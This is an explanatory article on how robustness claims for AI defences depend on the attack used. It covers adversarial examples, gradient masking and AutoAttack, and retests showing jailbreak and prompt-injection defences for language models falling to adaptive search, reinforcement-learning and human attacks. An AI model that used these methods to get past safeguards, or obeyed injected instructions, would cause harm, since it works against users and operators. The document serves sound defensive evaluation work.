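# How robustness claims for AI defences should be qualified, and whether defences that stop only cheap attacks should be disclosed as such

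## What does a robustness claim say, and why does it depend on the attack?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, intended to make attacks fail. Its designers usually publish it with a number, such as the share of attacks it blocks or the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack. That number depends on the attack used to measure it, and a more determined attacker might have got a worse result. Researchers worked out most of the rules for dealing with this problem on image classifiers in the late 2010s, and they are now arguing over them again for language models.

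### Three kinds of attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Two research groups independently found an effective way to fool one in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. The attacker changes the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model returns a different label. To find this altered picture, called an adversarial example, the attacker computes a gradient from the model's internal values. The gradient shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the model towards a mistake. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular method, takes many small steps in that direction and after each one brings the picture back within a permitted distance of the original.

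A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a role or by encoding the request in a form that its safety training did not cover. Others automate the process, using one language model to generate inputs and another to classify the target model's responses as harmful or harmless.

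In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's intent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and warns buyers about products whose makers claim to "stop" it.

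### The parts of a claim

A robustness figure means little until the reader knows six things about it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*, supplies a good specimen. In 2021 its top entry for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, came to this:

| Part of the claim | The entry |
|---|---|
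| Model | A large network of the WideResNet type, trained with extra data |
| Threat model | The attacker knows the whole model and wants any wrong label |
| Perturbation bound | 8/255 on each pixel value |
| Attack | AutoAttack |
| Budget | 100 steps per gradient-based run, and 5,000 queries for the attack that uses no gradients |
| Number | 66.58% robust accuracy, against 92.23% with no attack |

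Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so the bound of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8. Researchers settled on bounds small enough that no permitted change should alter what the picture shows.

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings, which Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that nobody would have to tune it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks the model's scores. AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, and *Reducing information dependency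 does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety.

The threat model deserves the most care. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For knowledge, it follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography: the attacker should be assumed to know how the defence works, and only something small and replaceable, like a key, should be kept secret. The threat model also determines which attacks refute a claim. If a paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs larger changes reveals something useful about the model but does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

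Robustness claims for language models mostly don't include a perturbation bound, since a jailbreaker may write anything, but they still depend on the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see only its output scores, and those who see only the text it writes. The reported number is also different. It is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which the attack achieves its aim within its budget.

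### Why a tested attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model permits. For a classifier $f$, test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

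The bracket equals 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, so the minimum is 0 if any permitted change causes an error. No one can try every permitted change. Finding the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

What a tester can do is run an attack $a$, which picks one change $\delta_a(x_i)$ for each input, and count the correct answers:

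$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_a(x_i))=y_i\right] \;\ge\; R.$$

The inequality holds because the attack's choice is one of the permitted changes, and the worst permitted change is at least as bad for the model. So every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poor attack gives a loose one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the bound and the true robust accuracy the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where accuracy on a random sample of pictures is an unbiased estimate, roughly as likely to be too high as too low. A figure from an attack errs in the model's favour, and testing more pictures with the same attack does not correct this.

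A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have missed an adversarial example that exists. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input, and anyone can check the example. As long as the model stays the same and the change to the input respects the threat model, no later experiment can raise the robust accuracy figure again. Defences that act at random complicate this, since the same input may get different answers on different runs. Because of this asymmetry, RobustBench's organisers gave the leaderboard a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any valid attack has reached. For the 2021 leader it was 66.56%, slightly below the AutoAttack result, because the model's developers had added another attack.

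An attack success rate, by contrast, is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve under the same conditions. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations of language models may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit.

### Certified robustness

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change to a given picture within a stated distance alters the model's answer. The share of pictures that the model labels correctly and whose certificates cover the whole perturbation bound is a lower bound on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. No future attack can therefore lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. Gaps this small are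 unusual, since certified accuracy is often well below accuracy under attack, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explains that the two sorts of claim fail differently. An author who reports 60% robust accuracy against an attack has already acknowledged failures on 40% of the images, so one more adversarial example does not refute the claim. On a test set of 10,000 images, it lowers the figure by 0.01 percentage points. A certificate guarantees that there are no failures within a given distance, so a single counterexample within that distance proves it false.

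Certified guarantees have counterexamples, because a proof about ideal numbers may not hold on a real computer. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) exploited rounding errors in the calculation of a certified distance. Its attacks searched among pictures just inside that distance and changed the model's answer in up to 15% of cases for a small neural network, and in more than half for random linear classifiers. Both rates should have been zero according to the certificates. The computer also rounded the size of the change in these tests; a stricter measurement gave lower rates, though still above zero. The paper proposes arithmetic that tracks the rounding error. Even when the arithmetic is right, certificates cover particular test inputs, not the next picture a user uploads, and some hold only with high probability.

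### Combining attacks input by input

Most evaluations use several attacks, and a simple mistake in combining their results can make a model look considerably more robust than it is. For example, a model might correctly classify 90 of 100 images when it isn't under attack. Attack A fools it on 30 of those 90 images and attack B on 40, with 15 images in both groups.

Robust accuracy appears to be 60% when measured with attack A alone and 50% with attack B alone. A real attacker may use whichever attack works on a given image, so an image counts as robust only if it survives both. Together the attacks fool 30 + 40 − 15 = 55 images and 35 survive, so robust accuracy is at most 35%. Reporting either the average of the two results, 55%, or the lower one, 50%, would overstate it.

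The number of images that survive both attacks depends on how many images both attacks succeed on. If A had succeeded only on images where B also did, 50 would have survived; if they had succeeded on entirely different images, 20 would have. Readers can't work out the right figure from the published averages alone, so Carlini and colleagues ask authors to take the worst result for each input before averaging. AutoAttack does this by running each of its attacks only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

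The correction is often small, because a strong attack tends to find most of the failures that a weaker one finds. For many of the models Croce and Hein tested, combining all four attacks lowered robust accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point or less compared with the best single attack. For one model, it lowered robust accuracy from 29.10% to 26.93%.

The example also shows why researchers should state the denominator. Jung and Szyller calculate attack success over the images the model originally classified correctly, which here gives 55 out of 90, or 61%. Robust accuracy is calculated over all 100 images, so the two figures do not add up to 100% even though they describe the same experiment.

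### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and gradient masking

A static attack is a fixed set of inputs collected before the defence is tested. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations of language models for relying heavily on static sets of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or on general-purpose attack programs run with small budgets. A static set gives a poor upper bound on robustness because the defender can block each input in it without blocking similar ones. A filter that recognises a known phrase is the extreme case, since an attacker can keep rewording the phrase.

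AutoAttack falls between the two. It computes new inputs for every model, so it isn't static, but its settings are the same for every defence. Croce and Hein therefore recommend it as a minimum test. The RobustBench organisers exclude three types of defence that it cannot evaluate reliably: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input.

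An attacker who knows the defence may pursue a different objective. Uesato and colleagues examined a detector that flags pictures unlike ordinary photographs. It caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored it, and none from an attacker who searched for pictures that were both misclassified and ordinary-looking.

Gradient masking is the most common way for a weak image classifier to look strong. PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image. Masking makes this gradient nearly zero or erratic around the original image, so PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that still exist.

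Croce and Hein describe a case so simple that it hardly counts as a defence. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Multiply every score by a large constant and the highest stays the highest, so the model makes the same decision on every possible picture and has exactly the same adversarial examples. Its computed confidence $p_y$ in the correct label, however, is now almost 1. The gradient that PGD normally follows is a sum of terms weighted by $1 - p_y$ and by the confidences in the wrong labels, all of which the computer now rounds to zero. PGD has no direction to move in and gives up. One published model had scores of this kind. It kept 79.67% accuracy against PGD in its usual form, barely below its 81.30% with no attack at all, and 41.16% against a version that ignores the scale of the scores. (Its authors had tested it more carefully than that and reported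 43.17%.)

Designers may mask gradients without meaning to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes: an operation such as rounding that has no useful gradient, randomness that changes the gradient on each run, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. It also lists symptoms: one large step beats many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or an attacker with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures. Another sign is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. Croce and Hein found this on a model where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%.

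### What "cheap" and "disclose" can mean

People call an attack cheap when it needs little computation, few attempts against the target, or little skill and knowledge. An attack that needs little of one often needs a lot of another. GCG, a well-known program for attacking language models, takes little expertise to run unchanged, but it uses a lot of computation and makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short string of text. An expert who persuades a model by hand uses almost no computation and perhaps a handful of attempts, but few people have that skill. Other attacks need little skill. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which the real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

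The three kinds of burden on an attacker protect a system to different degrees. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as robust if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. A limit on attempts can protect more, at least where the operator is monitoring the system. An attacker who has to refine a prompt injection over many tries leaves failed attempts behind, which David C recommends logging.

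"Disclosing" a weak defence is also ambiguous. It can mean publishing the defence at all, or stating how weak it is by reporting which attack breaks it, how often, and with what resources. A researcher who releases a defence's full code but reports only one favourable result, against an old attack, has published the defence without disclosing its weakness. A company can do the reverse by telling customers that its filter stops little beyond known attacks while keeping the design secret.

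## How far do reported numbers fall when the attack gets stronger?

Reported numbers often fall most of the way to zero, and researchers working on image classifiers knew this by 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who described the symptoms of gradient masking, also retested the nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Seven masked their gradients, and attacks designed around the masking broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The other two used adversarial training, in which the designers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered images.

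Authors then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, though often not well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences that their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks, all from ICLR and two similar conferences, and got past every one. So when an evaluation is described as "adaptive", readers can infer that the authors tried to break their own defence, but not how well they tried.

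### An image defence that AutoAttack overrated

AutoAttack, released the same year, spared authors much of this work. But it optimises the same objective against every model, and a defence can be built so that achieving that objective doesn't make the model fail.

DUCAT, a method from 2024, gives a classifier a dummy label for each real one. Training steers attacked pictures of cats, for example, towards the dummy label for "cat". When the model picks a dummy label, the system reports the real label paired with it, so the answer still counts as correct.

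Let $z_i$ be the model's score for label $i$, $y$ the correct label, $K$ the number of real labels and $y+K$ the dummy for $y$. AutoAttack looks for a change to the picture that achieves

$$z_y < \max_{i \neq y} z_i .$$

The easiest way to do this is to raise $z_{y+K}$, which is harmless. To cause a real error, an attacker has to beat both labels at once:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i .$$

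*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the second condition. A chart in the paper shows DUCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, falling from 56.80% under AutoAttack to 26.42% under DAWA. The main results table gives 58.61% and 29.52% for the same comparison. On either pair of figures, the defence lost about half its robust accuracy.

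The new attack didn't need more computation than AutoAttack. It ran for 1,000 steps rather than 4,900, and a 100-step version reduced accuracy to 32.01%. Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT on top of three kinds of adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 the new attack reversed AutoAttack's ranking of the three models. The model that AutoAttack ranked last, at 50.18%, came first under the new attack, at 39.83%, and anyone choosing by the AutoAttack figure would have picked the model that was weakest against the new attack.

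### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested defences for language models on a similar scale. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tests twelve recent defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, so they are not a random sample. Three change the prompt, the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a computer-optimised passage meant to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something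 the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection.

The attackers were of four kinds:

- The gradient-based attack was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an input, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each case, and training reinforces whatever scored well.
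- The search attack keeps a pool of candidate inputs and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The stronger attacks defeated all twelve defences. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and GCG on 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on all of them. StruQ failed in every case tested. Attackers could still switch a model protected by Data Sentinel to a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Attacks also got past MELON, more often when the attacker knew how it worked.

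For most of the prompt-injection defences, the test was AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which a model reads emails, files and messages and uses tools for its user. It comes with a fixed injection, which serves as the static attack. Meta-SecAlign's authors had reported an attack success rate of 2% there, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The results for the prompt-based defences and the filters depend heavily on the underlying model:

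| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static attack success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack success (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
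| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Nasr and colleagues report that attacks on the two AgentDojo prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, succeeded as little as 1% of the time in static tests and more than 95% of the time under the search attack. But the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, which by itself allowed only 5% of attacks to succeed in the same tests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it gave hardly any protection even against static attacks.

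A low static figure can be misleading. The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so any defence added to it would have scored a perfect 0%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without a defence. GPT-5 Mini was also the most resistant to the search attack, though Nasr and colleagues believe that attack would beat it too with a larger budget.

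PIGuard did best of the filters, at 71%, but the model it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks must come from blocking material the model needed. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

On the 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model that both attempted, the automated search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in 100%. This comparison favours the participants because it treats all of them as one attacker but counts only a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

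However, most individual submissions to the competition failed in the five challenges for which Nasr and colleagues published per-submission success rates, with no more than 44% succeeding on any model. On some models, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% succeeded with no defence and 44% with Spotlighting. This is probably because the two challenges drew different people, or the same people after more practice, rather than because Spotlighting helped the attackers.

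These figures can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the attack and the test both varied. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and mostly kept the test its developers had used. The AgentDojo search covered only 80 cases. The attackers were deliberately given a large budget, and against the filters they could see the filter's confidence score, which a real operator might hide. The study was meant to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need, and researchers disagree about whether increasing that effort counts as security.

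The study also left out CaMeL and similar defences, which fix a plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan. So the results don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

### Retests by other groups

Several groups have since attacked some of the same defences with other methods. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tested a small version of Meta-SecAlign on thirteen sets of tasks, such as answering questions from documents. They used a series of attacks, ending with their own, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. The average success rates on a single attempt were:

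| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two static attacks | 4% and 7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5% |
| Three search attacks | 11%, 16% and 21% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement-learning attack | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |
| PISmith, trained on more varied examples | 99% |

With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded almost every time even before the extra training. The series has no natural stopping point. An author who stopped after all three search attacks could have reported 21% in good faith and called the test adaptive. A sophisticated method also doesn't guarantee a strong attack, since ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than one of the fixed injections.

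PIGuard's figure varies almost as widely. Ma and colleagues used a limited attack that gets six rounds of revision per injection and learns only how often each version succeeded. It raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had low rates on static tests but reached up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. That test used 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, which raises the rate. With the 71% from Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard has at least four adaptive results, each a lower bound for one model, one set of cases and one limit on attack effort.

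Attack success also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request relies on the material the model reads. When the user spells out the action and its details, their attack got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases. When the user asks the model to do whatever a to-do list says, it succeeded in 54.2%. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction to the model, but in the second case the attacker can add what looks like another item on the list. A benchmark made up of precisely worded requests would therefore make the filter look better than it is in everyday use.

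### Defences that kept most of their number

On image classifiers, the robustness figures that have held up under stronger attacks have mostly come from adversarial training, and they were modest to begin with. The RobustBench leader of 2021 already misclassified a third of the images under AutoAttack, and an extra attack lowered its accuracy by almost nothing. Language model defences were published with near-zero attack success rates, so their reported robustness had much further to fall. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with such rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. They also argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for language models as it did for images, and that designers have to optimise new attacks during training. Even adversarial training doesn't protect every later addition to the model, since all three DUCAT models had it too.

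Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Meta-SecAlign on simple, fixed injections. In a revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that the model was broken and "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Two of them, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, have since worked on two successors and tested both against attacks that had beaten the original.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to prompt injection in *SecPO*. For each training example, an automated attacker searches through 240 attempts for a strong injection, and the model then trains on it. Under the search attack from Nasr and colleagues, with 800 attempts per task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 8.8% for SecPO and 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The worst result from three adaptive attacks was 13.3% for SecPO and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Performance on ordinary tasks did not drop noticeably.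 Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for the earlier study, also co-wrote *SecPO*, so the team is less likely to have run the attack badly.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, got a similar result without adversarial training. They trained a model on text containing simple injections, while a copy of the original model saw the same text without the injections and scored every token of the response. PISmith, retrained from scratch against each model, succeeded in 9.0% of cases against their model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 97.9% against the undefended model. Their model averaged 88.1% on ordinary tasks, the same as the undefended model. On tasks that involve using tools, however, they ran only a static attack.

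The PISmith paper also shows that an attack labelled "adaptive" can still be weak. Besides PISmith, it tests what it calls a basic adaptive attack, which adjusts an old trick to the model's own formatting. This attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 5.5% of cases, compared with 28.9% for a set of static attacks, so Meta-SecAlign would have looked strong if the paper had reported only the basic adaptive attack.

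Adversarial training helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the SecPO experiments, it reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and a new training objective reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Like SecOPD, the new objective compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on clean text. Meta-SecAlign's objective instead kept the model close to the original's behaviour on injected text, which was the behaviour its designers wanted to remove. This difference may matter as much as the strength of the attacks used in training.

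Both sets of results come from the defences' own designers, and Peng and colleagues warn that future attacks may break their model. The same caution applies to *SpanGuard* (2026), a defence that divides tool output into blocks and judges each separately. Its designers tested it with two search attacks modelled on those of Nasr and colleagues. One succeeded in 12.9% of cases and the other in none, so 12.9% is the more relevant figure.

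Other defences held up because they don't depend on recognising an injection. Progent limits the model to tool calls that fit the user's request, while CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted text from triggering important actions. If the rules are right, an attacker can't get a forbidden action through by rewording the injection. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

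These results are weaker evidence than they look, because six rounds of revision is a small number and several of the researchers who tested ROPE also developed it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) still treats it as an open question whether defences like CaMeL and Progent would withstand a strong attack by someone who knows their rules.

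Defences whose numbers hold up against stronger attacks can also make the model less useful for ordinary work. CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence on four of the five models Ma and colleagues tested, although Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Yin and colleagues found that, among seven defences that filter text or change the prompt, those that best resisted PISmith did so largely by blocking harmless text along with the attacks.

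## How can the strength and cost of an attack be measured and reported?

The filter PIGuard has at least four adaptive attack success rates, partly because its testers put in different amounts of effort. Comparing such figures requires some measure of that effort. Researchers use at least seven, and each leaves something out:

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | How much of the input the attacker may change | How hard the attacker searched |
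| Steps and restarts | How long the search went on | How much work each step took |
| Queries | Calls to the model, which its operator can count and limit | Work done elsewhere, for example on a copy of the model |
| Attempts | How often the attacker risked detection | The attacker's skill, and what one attempt taught the next |
| Floating-point operations | Computation, whatever the hardware | Human skill, delays and the risk of detection |
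| Human hours | Skill and invention | Large differences between people |
| Money | Computation and labour together, on the same scale as the attacker's gain | Anything without a price, and changes in prices |

Steps are the usual unit of computation for attacks on image classifiers, and they are unreliable. A step of PGD runs the model forward to get an answer and backward to get a gradient, but a step of another attack may take several times as much computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that some attacks also restart or tune their own settings internally, which adds computation that the step count doesn't include. Its benchmark, AttackBench, therefore counts every forward and backward pass.

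An attack's strength depends partly on its implementation, so even an exact count doesn't determine it. AttackBench scores an attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks tested. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% as implemented in one software library and 26% in another.

The word "query" is also ambiguous. AttackBench counts each forward or backward pass as one query, but for a language model, a query usually means one prompt and its answer. By the language-model definition, the gradient-based attack GCG makes 256,000 queries in its usual run. A study described below counts each whole step as one query, which would reduce the count for the same run to 500.

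Human effort is the hardest to record. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts in a prompt-injection competition run by the company Gray Swan. That is nearly 600 attempts each on average, but a small rewording counts the same as an idea that took all afternoon. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes new injections that American and British red-teamers wrote for a version of Claude. Their best one succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The post doesn't say how many hours they worked, so a reader can't tell whether this took an afternoon or a month.

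### Work factor and the cost of a step

In classical security, the strength of a system is its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. For instance, trying every key of a cipher with a 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ operations, and that is the cipher's work factor until someone finds a shortcut. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for jailbreaks. In its example, one model complies with a harmful request at once and another complies on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times the effort.

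Researchers can measure the effort an attack takes in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications a computer performs, and report it in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters over a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and computing a gradient adds about twice that number. Researchers can use these figures to estimate the compute needed for one step of quite different attacks.

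The template attack wraps the request in one of a few ready-made disguises. A step consists of the target model $M$ writing an answer and a judge model $J$ deciding whether the answer is harmful:

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{answer}} + 2N_J L_J .$$

The rewriting attack, PAIR, adds an attacker model $A$, which reads the last answer and rewrites the request:

$$c_{\text{rewriting}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A .$$

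GCG appends a short string to the request and improves it one token at a time. Each step computes one gradient, which the formula counts as three forward passes, and tries 128 candidate strings:

$$c_{\text{gradient}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + c_{\text{template}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request and the string together.

Suppose the target and the judge have 8 billion parameters each, and the texts are about the average lengths in the paper: a 250-token answer, 2,000 tokens for the judge to read, and 100 tokens for the request and string. A template step then takes 36 TFLOPs and a gradient step takes 246, about seven times as much. But the judge accounts for 32 of the template step's 36 TFLOPs, and a real attacker could read the answer instead of running a judge. Without the judge, the gradient step would take more than fifty times as much compute as the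 template step.

### Risk-compute curves

To draw a risk-compute curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues run an attack on many harmful requests and stop each run at its first success or after ten steps. For each number of steps $\lambda$, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computation spent per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. They summarise the curve in two ways.

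The compute to 50% risk is the value of $\bar C$ at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests. It is an average over all requests, including those where the attack failed, so the compute per success at that point is about double that value. If the attack never succeeds on half the requests, the value is infinite.

Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the total computation. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. This definition gives the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1, but the paper reports average efficiency as risk per TFLOP, so its figures must include a further division by computation.

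The main experiment used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and repeated each run ten times. Tulu3 is a family of open models with 8 billion parameters, published at four successive stages of training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

| Model | TFLOPs to 50% risk: gradient | Rewriting | Templates | Success after ten steps: gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
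|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu3-SFT | never | never | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu3-DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu3-RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
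| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

On Tulu3-DPO, rewriting succeeded on 75% of requests after ten steps, compared with 67% for templates, but it took twice as much computation to succeed on half the requests. The gradient attack took almost thirteen times as much as templates. An evaluation using only the gradient attack could therefore have reported 521 TFLOPs for a model that templates can break with 41. Any measured work factor is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack that needs less computation may exist, just as robust accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

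Safety training on Qwen3-4B cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient attack, GCG, from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. That would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to break. Protection also varied by topic. Under the template attack, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much compute for requests involving harassment as for those involving cybercrime.

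The gradient attack cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table as on the smallest, and the template attack cost 2.8 times as much. Part of this increase arises because each step takes more compute on a larger model, even if the model is no harder to fool. When the attacker works through a company's service, the company runs the model, so the attacker doesn't have to supply that compute.

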